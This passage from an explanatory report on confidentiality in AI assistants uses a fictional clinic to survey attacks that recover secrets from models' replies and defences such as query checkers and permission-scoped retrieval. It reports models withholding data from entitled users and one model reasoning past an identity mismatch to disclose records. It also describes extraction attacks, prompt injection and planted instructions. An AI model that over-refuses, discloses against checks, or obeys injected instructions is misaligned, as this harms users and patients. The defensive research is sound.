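Preparing the attack takes far more questions than carrying it out. The training replies for the digit-by-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000 at list prices, but the attacker collects them through their own account and can then use the decoder against any assistant built on the same model. Carrying out the attack takes only one question per digit to the victim's assistant, so a limit of twenty questions a day wouldn't stop it.

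### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues think that the main cause is suppression: a model that has been told to protect a number also avoids it where it would be harmless. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − (how often the protected number appears ÷ how often it would appear by chance).

A model scores 1 if it never writes the protected number and 0 if it writes it as often as any other number. A given two-digit number should make up 1% of a random list. Opus scored 0.63, so the protected number made up about 0.37% of its lists.

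Suppose the protected number is 47, and the model never writes it but chooses evenly among the other numbers from 00 to 99. An attacker who collects 500 numbers will find 47 missing. On average, less than one other number will be missing by chance, so 47 stands out. Real models produce some numbers more often than others even without a secret, which is one reason the attacker needs a decoder trained on the same model.

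Several results support this explanation. The models that suppressed the number most also tended to leak most, although this pattern mainly reflects the difference between the leaky models and the resistant ones. GPT-5.4 suppressed the number slightly more than Opus did but leaked less. When the researchers added other numbers of the same length to the context, the decoder recovered the protected one from the leaky models far more often than chance, but never did better than chance with the others.

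The wording of the instruction also affected how often the decoder identified each digit of a two-digit secret, as the table shows. Guessing would be right 10% of the time for each digit.

| How the context protected the number | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long formal policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short sentence | 5% | 17% | 69% |
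| PIN in a personal file marked confidential | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, a more forceful instruction made the number easier to recover. The researchers had trained the decoder only on replies given under the standard instruction, so some of the lower recovery rates may reflect different traces rather than weaker ones. The test also used only ten secret numbers. Still, an operator who responds to a leak by writing a longer confidentiality rule could make this kind of leak worse.

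When the secret had eight digits, the decoder always identified its first digit from Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies. Avoiding the whole number can't explain this, because a random list would almost never contain a particular eight-digit number anyway. The model must also have changed how it chose leading digits.

The wording and length of a reply can also carry traces of a secret. In another test, the researchers gave six of the models 178 requests from real users, with a one-digit secret in the context, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that used the general meaning of the remaining text identified the secret 61% of the time for Opus. One that used the length of the reply was right 41% of the time for GPT-5.4. There were only ten possible secrets, so guessing would again have been right 10% of the time, and the task was much easier than finding a PIN.

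### Was a particular fact in the context?

Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts about a person instead of numbers. They used one of the invented users from Mireshghallah and colleagues' benchmark, described earlier, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about that user. The model then wrote routine messages, and a trained decoder predicted which facts had been in the model's context.

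The researchers measured this by the attacker's advantage, the share of present facts it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported. Guessing scores 0. The decoder scored 0.319, while a language model that looked for disclosed facts in the messages scored 0.058. In one case, the decoder detected that the context mentioned two books on adoption, although the message explained changes in the user's productivity at work and never mentioned the books.

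The decoder's higher score came with many false alarms. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but also reported 32% of those that were absent, a likelihood ratio of 2. If Paul thought there was a 10% chance that a fact was in the context, a positive result would raise his estimate only to 18%. When the researchers set the decoder to raise no more false alarms than the text-reading judge, which reported 2.4% of absent facts, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8%. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 and raise a 10% estimate to 39%.

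The test covered a single user, and the decoder was trained in advance to detect 15 specific facts, so it doesn't show that an attacker could discover an unexpected fact about a stranger. The researchers also recovered social security numbers from personal-assistant agents, but that attack used prompt injection (instructions slipped into the model's input) to create a channel for the number, so we can infer little about ordinary replies from this result.

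### An attacker with a copy of the model

Anyone can download some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to train a decoder, because they can compute the relevant probabilities themselves.

In the November 2026 study mentioned in the previous section, Bhardwaj and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3 8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker then took each list and calculated how probable the model would have been to write it with a given PIN in the prompt. For each candidate PIN s, the score is

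score(s) = sum over all lists of the average log probability of the list's tokens, if the PIN were s.

The attacker guesses the PIN with the highest score first. The calculation is the same as in the guessing game, except that the probabilities come directly from the model and each list counts equally, whatever its length.

To rule out simple copying, the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in only one digit. With about 20 of the remaining lists for each PIN, the attacker's first guess was right for 24 of 50 PINs, and its first five guesses included the right PIN for 36. A random guess would have been right once in 10,000 attempts.

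The attack needs replies that can vary. In an easier test, the attacker had to tell from a single list which of four PINs, if any, was in the context. It was right 77% of the time with the usual lists. When the model had to choose numbers from 1 to 10, it wrote almost the same list whatever the PIN, and the attacker was right only 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

Stricter instructions helped here, unlike in the tests by Fairoze and colleagues. The attacker's accuracy on the easier test fell from 79% in a repeat run to 60% when the model was told not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44% when it was warned of an audit for leaks. The two studies used different models and instructions, so an operator can't assume a stricter rule will have either effect.

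The full attack did much worse on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5 Mini and none of six from OLMo 2 7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with one of those models also gave poorer results than scoring them with Qwen itself. An attacker therefore seems to need the target model's weights, which nobody outside the company has for a proprietary model. However, *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of up to 80% against models that process images and text, using harmless questions and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target.

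### Secret words in stories

Sometimes another model can find the secret just by reading the reply, without the trained decoder that Fairoze and colleagues needed or the weights that Bhardwaj and colleagues needed. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to say which one went with a given word.

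The secret word never appeared in any story, but the reader still chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models, compared with 50% for guessing. Some stories made the word easy to identify. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. Given up to 20 attempts and no options to choose from, the reader named the word for 14 of 30 Opus stories.

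The stories still carried traces of the secret word when the models were told to avoid every theme connected with it. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The reader now chose the wrong story 75% of the time for Opus and 91% of the time for GPT-5.4, so someone who knew about the instruction could reverse the reader's choices and be right that often. This resembles suppression, with themes in place of numbers. The instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, and success fell from 45 of 210 stories to 2 of 210.

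Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models mostly repeated a few stock jokes. Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly for only one of the five models tested.

A secret consisting of one vivid word is unusually easy to detect in a story, because the prompt contains almost nothing else to write about. A long medical record surrounded by other text might leave a fainter trace, though a reader who only has to choose between two diagnoses doesn't need a strong one.

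### Adding noise to the probabilities

If the secret leaks through the model's probabilities, an operator could try to disguise them. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to Qwen's scores for the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. The attacker recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise and none with strong noise.

The comparison is weak evidence that noise works. It used few PINs, and the noisy model also stored its weights less precisely than the model without noise, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the lower precision. The attacker might also recover more PINs by collecting more lists. The noise did modest harm when it affected only numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 8.8 with moderate noise and 10.3 with strong noise. Adding the same noise to every token raised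 perplexity to 19 and 252, which would ruin the text.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, propose a more careful method based on differential privacy. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the private text in the context and once without it, and mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p = λ × p_with + (1 − λ) × p_without.

It uses the largest λ, between 0 and 1, that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p_without. Suppose a word has a probability of 2% without Nora's record and 8% with it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If λ is 0.25, the word's probability becomes 3.5% and the ratio falls to 1.75.

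In a test of DP-Fusion, models paraphrased court documents, and an attacker tried to pick the hidden names, dates or case numbers from five options. The attacker was right up to 63% of the time when a model had received the whole document and an instruction to protect privacy. With DP-Fusion, the attacker's best method was right 27% to 29% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

However, deleting the private words before the model saw them worked about as well. The best attack was right 29% of the time, and the paraphrases were of similar quality. The formal guarantee was also loose, since the smallest ε in the main tests was about 16, which would allow a likelihood ratio of nearly nine million over a whole document. An older method that mixes in equal probabilities for every possible word did much worse. Enough mixing to stop the attacker badly degraded the text, and with little mixing,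 the attacker was right 66% of the time.

DP-Fusion might be useful when a reply has to draw on private text, which a reply to Paul's request for random numbers does not.

### Could this happen at a clinic or a bank?

None of these attacks works at Alder House if the software keeps Nora's record out of Paul's context.

If the clinic does load her record, Paul still has to know what kind of secret he is looking for. The number decoders of Fairoze and colleagues produce a fixed number of digits, so he needs to know the secret's length. This is little trouble for birth dates, PINs and social security numbers, which have standard formats. He might also be able to recover a diagnosis from a short list, but nobody in these studies tried to. A doctor's free-text notes have no such list, and Fairoze and colleagues leave them to future work.

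The researchers also say that the instructions must single out the protected value, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. A clinic's rule is more likely to cover whole records than to name one field. In one test, a personal file held a two-digit PIN among other numbers, and its only instruction was to keep everything in it confidential. The decoder recovered only 3% of PINs from Opus and 1% from GPT-5.4, compared with 1% for guessing. But it recovered 60% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently because the label "PIN" was enough to single out the number for that model.

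Paul would also need the assistant to write long lists of random numbers. An assistant that handles only appointments would give him little evidence, because replies about opening hours hardly vary. If a weak model had Nora's record in its context, he could probably get her details more easily by stating a wrong value and letting the assistant correct it. Statistical traces matter more for strong models that resist such tricks, because refusing to reveal the record doesn't remove the traces.

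A bank's setup is closer to the experiments if its assistant has a customer's PIN or security code in its context. A cash machine that blocks a card after three wrong PINs offers some protection against guessing, but an attacker who matched the results of Bhardwaj and colleagues would find 48% to 72% of PINs within three attempts. The bank can avoid this by having separate software check the code and give the model only the result.

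Personal assistants are harder to protect, because Nora's own assistant has a legitimate reason to hold her records and also writes messages to other people. Paul would need only a few emails from her assistant, not an account at the clinic. The test with 15 facts, the closest to this situation, suggests that such emails could strengthen a suspicion he already has but would rarely prove it.

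## Which defences remove the difference?

Alder House can try to prevent these leaks by giving the model better instructions or by changing the software around it. Adding an instruction is easier, since anyone who can edit the system prompt can do it in minutes. But an instruction leaves Nora's record in Paul's context, so the clinic depends on the model to keep the record from affecting the reply in any way.

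### Asking the model to check permissions

Confidentiality rules usually have exceptions, and a model that applies one has to work out who is asking. Otroshi Shahreza tested this with the rule mentioned earlier, which lets a person's registered representative receive that person's data. In one test, the record named a different representative or none at all. In another, someone logged in to Emma's account said she was Liliane, using her partner's login, and asked for Roger's social security number and diagnosis. Roger's record named Liliane as his representative, but the model had only the user's word that she was Liliane.

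The table shows how often each model disclosed the number or the diagnosis.

| Model | Registered representative, reasoning on | User not named in the record, reasoning on | Impersonation, reasoning off | Impersonation, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 28% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 6% | 87% | 72% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 94% | 62% | 50% | 87% |
| Apertus 8B | 52% | 33% | 31% | 57% |
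| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0% | 84% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 81% | 2% | 29% | 6% |

Reasoning helped the Gemma models and the larger Olmo model because they used it to compare the name in the message with the name on the account. Qwen3 8B also detected the mismatch, but its reasoning then justified ignoring it. Apertus 8B and the smaller Olmo model disclosed more with reasoning on. An operator who replaces the model, or turns off reasoning to save money, could therefore change who can obtain a record without editing the rule.

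The more careful models also wrongly withheld data. Olmo 3.1 32B failed to give it to 19% of the representatives who were entitled to it. Ordinary software could compare the account with the representative named in the record and get the same result every time.

### Asking the model to be discreet

In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested a more general instruction. They invented 48 people and gave each an assistant that could search that person's chats, emails, purchases and blog posts. Some of these records contained secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. Another model questioned the assistant for up to ten rounds, either asking about a secret directly or steering the conversation towards it.

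When asked direct questions, five models from 2025 revealed secrets to people who shouldn't know them in an average of 16.3% of conversations. A prompt telling the models to safeguard secrets cut this to 5.4%. The search tool still fetched a document containing such a secret in about 64% of turns, with or without this instruction. The prompt instructed only the models, so the whole improvement depended on them withholding what the tool had fetched. The rate rose for one model, Kimi K2, from 14.6% to 18.1%.

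The 5.4% probably understates what people could learn, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only explicit and complete disclosures, not hints like the refrigerator for insulin. The assistants also withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them. Across both kinds of questioning, this happened in 36% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 28% with the privacy prompt.

An instruction can also work less well for one kind of recipient than for another. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models with the same records and data policy, changing only the description of the recipient. When replying in plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a person using a secure portal and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. For healthcare records, the rates were 59% and 83%. When the models had to reply in JSON,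 a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the overall rates were almost the same, at 82.6% and 83.1%.

Most of these requests were designed to extract data, and in a separate test with ordinary requests the leak rate was 12%. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The word "agent" may not explain the rise in leaks. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an AI agent, and the last two figures were too close to tell apart. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest rise in the main test, from 68% to 91%, but the follow-up didn't confirm it.

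These results suggest that a clinic should repeat its tests before it lets patients' own AI assistants talk to its assistant. They don't show that Paul could get more data by claiming to be a program, because the description of the recipient was in the system prompt.

Developers can also build permission levels into the model itself, as *Permit* (2026) does by altering the model's internal representations. In an example with a patient's record, users at the lowest level get only a generic statement, while users at the highest level get both identity and medical details. But *Permit* counts a leak only if the reply contains text from a forbidden field, so its test would miss a one-word confirmation or a refusal that itself reveals information.

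### Checking every database query

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems. Adaptive attackers still recovered protected information in about a third of the 14 studies that scored the text users received, compared with 4% of the studies that scored whether a system blocked access. Few of the surveyed studies used adaptive attackers, so part of the gap may come from weaker testing. But there is also a good theoretical reason to expect blocking access to work better.

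Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) give this reason for ordinary web applications in *Blockaid*. Blockaid is a program that intercepts every query an application sends to its database. The operator writes the access policy as a set of *views*, which are queries whose results a given user may see. At Alder House, one view might return the logged-in patient's own appointments and another the opening hours. Blockaid lets a query through only if it can prove that the views, together with the answers already received, determine the result.

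Paul's own next appointment passes this test, but Nora's fails because two appointment books could look identical through Paul's views and still list different next appointments for Nora.

The earlier answers matter because applications often check a permission before they fetch the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a calendar whose users may see details of events they attend. If the application requests the title of event 5 without first checking whether the user attends, Blockaid blocks the query, even if the user does attend. If the application checks first and the result confirms that the user attends, Blockaid allows the same query. Like a simulatable auditor, Blockaid uses no hidden data to decide, so a blocked query doesn't reveal any.

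To state the condition exactly, let Q₁, …, Qₙ be the earlier queries for the same web request and O₁, …, Oₙ their answers. A new query Q complies with the policy if, for every pair of possible databases D and D′,

V(D) = V(D′) for every view V, and Qᵢ(D) = Qᵢ(D′) = Oᵢ for every earlier query, together imply Q(D) = Q(D′).

Noninterference is the corresponding condition for the whole application P. For every request r from the user, it requires that

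V(D) = V(D′) for every view V implies P(r, D) = P(r, D′).

Zhang and colleagues prove that if Blockaid allows only compliant queries, the application satisfies noninterference. For example, Paul's views are the same for the real appointment book and a copy without Nora's entry. The application's first query complies, so it gets the same answer from both books. The application therefore sends the same second query in both cases, which again gets the same answer. This continues until the application produces the same page for both books.

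They also prove that a checker given only the queries and their answers can't safely be more lenient. If it allowed a query whose answer differed between the two books, someone could write an application that displayed the answer.

The proof assumes a deterministic application, but it extends to an assistant that chooses words at random, because a given reply has the same probability whenever the input is the same. Blockaid also suits language models because it can't track what an application does with the data, so it treats everything the application fetches as visible to the user.

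The researchers tried Blockaid on a social network, an online shop and a course-management system. They had to change between 19 and 96 lines of code in each, partly because the applications sometimes fetched data before checking whether the user was allowed to see it. Once Blockaid had stored its decisions for common queries, it added up to 12% to typical page-loading times. Writing the policies took more work. One researcher spent about a month on the shop's policy, mostly working out from the code what the rules were meant to be. While writing the policy for the course system, the researchers found that students could download an unreleased handout from a page where the developers had forgotten to hide it.

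Blockaid assumes that the login is correct and that users can't exploit timing or other side channels. It also checks only queries that read data.

### When a user can write to the database

A user who isn't allowed to read a table can still learn what it contains by trying to change it. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) describes such a user, who can add people to the table. To find out whether Bob is in it, the user tries to add him. If Bob is already there, the database returns an error because it doesn't allow duplicates.

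In another attack, a user adds a name to one table, which sets off a *trigger*, a small program that the database runs automatically after a change. The trigger looks the name up in a secret table and, if it finds a match, changes a third table that the user can read. Both attacks worked on all six database systems that Guarnieri and colleagues tested, including Oracle, PostgreSQL and MySQL.

To cover such attacks, they compare whole histories of a database instead of single snapshots. Two histories look the same to Paul if, in both, he gave the same commands, got the same results, and could see the same data before each command and at the end. The system keeps data confidential if everything Paul can deduce in one history is also true in every other history that looks the same to him. Their access checker refuses any command that might break this condition, which stops both attacks. It also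 refuses some harmless commands, and they point out that no algorithm can avoid this while remaining secure for every possible query.

Alder House has the same problem when someone registers with an email address that already belongs to a patient.

### Limiting what the model retrieves

Noninterference holds for a language model if the software gives it only documents that the user may see. Wutschitz and colleagues also point out practical advantages of this approach. A permission change takes effect at the next search, whereas a model trained on private records would need retraining. In a conversation with several people, the software can limit retrieval to documents that all of them may see, so it would not retrieve Nora's diagnosis in a chat with Nora and Ida.

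In one set of experiments, GPT-3 predicted the summaries of scientific articles. When it could retrieve only other articles by the same authors, its perplexity on one collection was 9.7 (lower is better), compared with 10.9 without retrieval and 10.6 after training on the whole collection. Respecting permissions can therefore be compatible with useful answers, although predicting summaries is very different from answering patients' questions.

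Permission to see a whole document may be too broad, because a timetable that Ida is allowed to see might name other patients. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions again after retrieval and remove names and other details the user is not allowed to see. The software must remove them without leaving a visible gap, which would show that something was there.

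The same review warns that a permitted document can contain instructions planted by an attacker. If a message from Paul ended up in Nora's file, her assistant might follow his instructions while it had her record in its context. Checking that Nora is allowed to read her own file wouldn't prevent this.

### "Forbidden" and "not found"

Keeping the record out of the context isn't enough if the lookup tool has the same flaw as the web services described earlier and returns "forbidden" when Nora has an entry and "not found" when she doesn't. The context then shows whether she has an entry, even without the record itself.

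In the earlier notation, a reply that satisfies noninterference is a function g(x, D_U) of the question and the permitted data. With the tool's result code c, it becomes

g(x, D_U, c),

and c changes if someone deletes Nora's entry. The proof no longer applies.

The clinic could tell the model to answer both codes in the same way, but that would again rely on an instruction. After "not found", for example, a helpful model might offer to register Nora as a new patient.

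The software can avoid the difference by silently removing forbidden rows, so that both searches return an empty list. Zhang and colleagues object that this can mislead users, who don't know that anything is missing. An assistant that receives an empty list might tell Ida that Nora has no appointment. Blocking the query without looking for the entry is safer. Whether or not the entry exists, the model then receives the same true message: this user may not ask about other people's appointments.

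### Replacing a reply that leaks

An operator sometimes has to put secret text in the system prompt because that text controls how the assistant behaves. To protect such prompts, *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) proposes software that checks each finished reply and, if it detects a leak, has the model write another reply without the secret prompt.

To detect leaks, it calculates M(r), the average log probability of the reply's tokens given the secret prompt. It then compares two distributions of this value, which the operator has estimated in advance. One comes from replies written with the prompt and the other from replies written without it. Their ratio is

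Λ = f_with(M(r)) ÷ f_without(M(r)).

If Λ is above a threshold, the software treats the reply as a leak. The operator sets the threshold according to what share of leaks they can tolerate missing, and the target in the main tests was 5%.

Jiang and colleagues explain why the software shouldn't simply refuse when it detects a leak. In their example, a secret prompt limits an email assistant to 100 words. The attacker tells it to repeat a sentence stating its word limit, and tries many different numbers. A version that returned nothing when it detected a leak repeated most of the sentences but not those with numbers close to 100, which revealed the limit.

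The full version instead generates a new reply with a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. It repeated the sentence for every number, so the attacker could no longer tell which number was right.

The researchers also measured how much of the prompt an attacker could recover. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 79 real system prompts. A score of 100 would mean that the recovered text had exactly the same meaning as the prompt.

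| Defence | Requests designed to extract the prompt | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No secret prompt to reveal | 73.2 | 83.0 |

With PromptKeeper in place, an attacker using extraction requests did no better than when there was no secret to find. An attacker using ordinary questions still did slightly better than with no secret. This gap is small compared with the margins of error, but tests on Mistral 7B found a gap in the same direction, with scores of 86.8 and 83.5.

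An attacker might also recognise the replacement replies. If the secret prompt tells an assistant to write in a distinctive style, a sudden plain answer suggests that the software has replaced a reply. Writing a second reply also takes time, and the tests didn't check whether an attacker could notice the delay. Jiang and colleagues describe a version for streamed replies that switches to the dummy prompt partway through instead of starting again, which should reduce the delay. The email example shows that the method can remove one difference, but not that replacement replies are indistinguishable in general.

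PromptKeeper is also a poor fit for patient records. It needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and it has to estimate new distributions whenever the secret text changes. More importantly, Paul's assistant doesn't need Nora's record. If the clinic can generate a reply without her record after detecting a leak, it can do so every time and won't need the detector.

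### Step 1: Verify identity

Alder House can combine these ideas by rebuilding its assistant in five steps. First, the software takes the requester's identity from the login and ignores any name or role mentioned in the chat. Liliane's story would then make no difference, because the software would treat her as Emma.

The clinic should also give new accounts no access to existing records, because anyone can open one in Nora's name. To link her account to her record, Nora enters a code that the clinic gives her in person or sends to the phone number it already has for her.

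After this step, someone with Nora's password or unlocked phone can still see everything she can. Paul can no longer pose as Nora, but he can still ask about her from his own account, and the replies he gets haven't changed yet.

### Step 2: Limit every lookup to the user

Next, the clinic removes the name field from the lookup tool. The model can request "this user's next appointment", and the software fills in the account number. However Paul phrases his question, the search can't reach Nora's entry.

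Ida's own account stores her permission and the one detail it covers, the time to collect Nora. The software gives the model only that time, so the model has no diagnosis to reveal. This prevents the mistake Qwen3 32B made when it revealed diagnoses to representatives who had access only to administrative data.

Paul now gains nothing from correction requests, repeated questions or lists of random numbers, because Nora's record isn't in the context of his conversation. He can still observe what patients share, such as the free slots, the registration form and the speed of the server. Separate caches and searches that skip other patients' rows solve much of the timing problem. Paul can also try booking references and links instead of names.

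### Step 3: Return one result for absent and forbidden records

Some tools need an identifier, such as the reference number of a booking to cancel. The software should look for that number only among the user's own bookings. Whether Paul enters Nora's reference or an invented one, the search fails in the same way, because the software never checks whether the number belongs to someone else.

The clinic could instead find the booking, check the permission and change "forbidden" to "not found" before replying. This is riskier because an error message that was missed or an extra delay could bring the difference back.

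With this step in place, the model receives the same information whether or not Nora is a patient. Its wording can still vary between replies.

### Step 4: Use one fixed refusal

Random variation can mislead Paul even if it reveals nothing. The model might tell him "I can't discuss Nora's treatment" and then, when he asks about Ben, "I can't find anyone called Ben." Both replies would have a likelihood ratio of 1, but Paul doesn't know that. A wrong conclusion could lose Nora her job as easily as a right one, and it could do the same to someone who has never been to the clinic.

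The software therefore answers every such question with the same sentence: "I can only help with your own appointments, or with those of someone who has given you access." It may misread a question and refuse a patient who is asking about herself. That refusal is inconvenient, but it leaks nothing if the software decides without using her record.

If Nora withdraws her permission, Ida will still notice, because she will get the fixed sentence instead of a time. No wording can hide this, so the clinic should warn Nora before she makes the change.

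### Step 5: Send confirmations to the contact on file

Paul can still test Nora's email address by entering it in the registration form. If the clinic replies that the address already has an account, he knows that she has registered.

The form should instead say "We have sent a message to this address" every time. If the address is new, the message contains a link to complete the registration. If it belongs to a patient, the message says that someone tried to register and offers a link to log in. Only a person who can read the inbox can tell which message arrived. The page must also look the same and load equally fast in both cases.

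The form shouldn't reject a second registration with the same name and birth date either. The clinic can create a separate account and let staff merge the records once they have checked who the person is. It should send confirmations of existing patients' bookings to the contact details on file, never to an address typed into the chat.

Paul may still see a message on Nora's lock screen, or a husband may read it in a shared inbox, so the sender's name and the subject line shouldn't mention addiction. Paul can also annoy people by entering their addresses repeatedly, so the clinic needs to limit the number of messages per address. The limit must be the same for patients and non-patients.

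### What the free slots still reveal

None of these steps hides the fact that the 10:40 slot on Tuesday is no longer available. In the earlier example, seeing this raised from 10% to 53% the probability Paul gave to Nora having booked it.

The clinic could update the list only once a night. If three in ten free slots fill on an ordinary day, a missing slot the next morning has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and raises Paul's estimate to 27%. However, the list will show some slots that are already taken. If Paul tries to book 10:40 that afternoon and the assistant says it has gone, he again learns the same day that the slot was filled.

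The clinic could protect patients better by not publishing a list. Patients could say which mornings or afternoons suit them, and the clinic could send each patient a time later. Paul could still ask for Tuesday morning and learn whether it was full, but not which slot had been taken or when. Patients could no longer choose an exact time and would have to wait for an answer, which might discourage some from seeking treatment.

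If the clinic decides to keep the list, it is deliberately releasing some information, which security researchers call *declassification*. Guarnieri and colleagues note that their definition would need to include declassification to tell intended leaks from accidental ones. The clinic should make this choice explicit, or someone may later assume that the system reveals nothing.

### What honest users lose

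If Nora mistypes a booking reference, she gets the same reply as Paul would and can't tell whether she made a mistake or the clinic lost her booking. If she mistypes her email address when registering, she sees a notice that she will get a message, but she never receives it.

The clinic can reduce these problems without revealing who its patients are. Once Nora has logged in, the assistant can list her bookings so that she doesn't have to type a reference. Where people have to type a number, it can include a check digit calculated from the other digits. This catches any single wrong digit without a database lookup. The assistant can then say "That number isn't valid, please check it", because the reply depends only on what the user typed.

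Relatives have more to lose from a strict identity check. Liliane may have been Roger's representative, using her partner's login because she had no account, and the check would have denied her access. If the clinic makes it difficult to add a representative, patients may share their passwords instead, which gives a helper access to everything rather than one detail. The clinic should therefore offer to add a representative when a patient first registers.

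That doesn't help if Nora's mother has never had permission and needs to reach her urgently. Staff can take a message for any name a caller gives, say "We'll pass this on if we can", and deliver it only if the person is a patient. The mother can get information to Nora this way, although she won't know whether it arrived.

Some of these drawbacks exist even when the rule stays in the prompt. In *PrivacyBench*, the assistants kept secrets from people who were allowed to know them in more than a quarter of cases, even with the better prompt. Software that checks an up-to-date list of permissions doesn't make that kind of mistake.

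### When a small leak is acceptable

At Alder House, these drawbacks are justified because knowing that someone is a patient reveals their diagnosis. Many organisations risk less by confirming that a record exists. Paul already knows that Nora works for his company, so he learns nothing when its personnel assistant confirms that she has a staff record. A reply such as "Did you mean Nora Lindqvist?" helps honest colleagues and does no harm.

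The same assistant shouldn't reveal whether Nora has a disciplinary file or a record of long-term sick leave. The operator therefore has to decide separately for each kind of record whether the assistant may reveal that one exists, based on what its existence implies.

Most patients wouldn't mind if a dentist's AI assistant confirmed that they were registered, but the confirmation could help a violent former partner find someone who has moved away. An operator who accepts this leak still needs a rate limit, because a complete list is more valuable than a single confirmation. A criminal could use the list to send every patient convincing messages that appear to come from the dentist.

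The dentist could let patients choose to be unlisted, as telephone companies do. The assistant would confirm only listed patients and reply "There is no listing for that name" about everyone else. If one patient in twenty is unlisted, this reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and lowers a stranger's suspicion that someone is a patient from 10% to about 0.6%. A former partner who starts at the same 10% but is sure the person would have chosen to be unlisted learns nothing from the reply.

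## How can an operator test an assistant for these leaks?

The simplest way for Alder House to test its rebuilt assistant is to ask for Nora's data from an unauthorised account and search the replies for her birth date, diagnosis or appointment time. This would catch a reply that states these details outright, but it would miss a "yes" to a correct guess, a delay, or a refusal that the assistant gives only about patients. It can also raise a false alarm when a reply only repeats a value the requester supplied.

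A better test is to change the record and check whether the replies change too. Otroshi Shahreza did this with paired records, and Huang and colleagues did it by repeating every case without the sensitive memories.

### Two copies of the appointment book

The clinic makes two copies of a synthetic database. In copy A, the 10:40 appointment on Tuesday belongs to Nora. In copy B, it belongs to an invented patient called Vera, and Nora has no record. The slot is taken in both copies, so Paul sees the same free times. If the clinic instead deleted Nora's appointment from copy B, the slot would become free, and the test would detect a difference in the free times, which the clinic has chosen to publish.

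A program then logs in with Paul's permissions and asks each copy every question 200 times. The questions should cover the attacks described so far, including right and wrong guesses, misspelled names, attempts to register with Nora's email address, and harmless requests such as lists of random numbers. For every reply, the program records the wording, the length, the delay and whether the assistant refused.

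Finally, a classifier tries to work out which copy each reply came from. Suppose it answers "A" whenever a reply r falls in some set S, and "B" otherwise. Half of the replies come from each copy, so the chance that it is right is

½ + ½ × (Pr[r ∈ S, given copy A] − Pr[r ∈ S, given copy B]).

Under noninterference, the two probabilities are equal for every S, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. If a classifier reliably does better, noninterference has failed, even if nobody can identify which feature of the replies revealed the record.

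In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that a statistical test of whether outputs depend on an input is a test of noninterference. They wanted to know how Google chose advertisements. In an earlier experiment they discuss, a profile of a gay man received many more advertisements for nursing schools. Searching the advertisements for references to sexuality would not have revealed this.

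AI developers have begun to use paired tests too. *SecureClaw* (2026), a security design for AI agents, uses 122 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair differ in exactly one sensitive place, and the pairs cover 19 kinds of place where a secret might appear. Alder House also needs more than one pair, because an assistant might hide Nora's appointment but reveal a change in her diagnosis.

### Keeping other differences out

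If the clinic tests copy A in the morning and copy B in the afternoon, the classifier may tell them apart by how busy the server was. The program should therefore choose a copy at random before each run. It should also clear the caches and start a new session, so that one run doesn't affect the next. Tschantz and colleagues found that browsers could affect one another even when they shared no cookies or history. In one experiment, browsers running alone received 37 different advertisements, while those running alongside others received 25.

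Details unrelated to privacy can also change the results. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, repeated a security test after changing only a random seed in the testing software. The seed affected the order in which an AI agent saw its tools, which reversed up to 17% of one agent's results. The attacks' overall success rate moved by at most five percentage points because many of the reversals cancelled out.

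The clinic can check for such problems by running the whole test on two identical copies of the database. If the classifier can tell the copies apart, the test itself is faulty.

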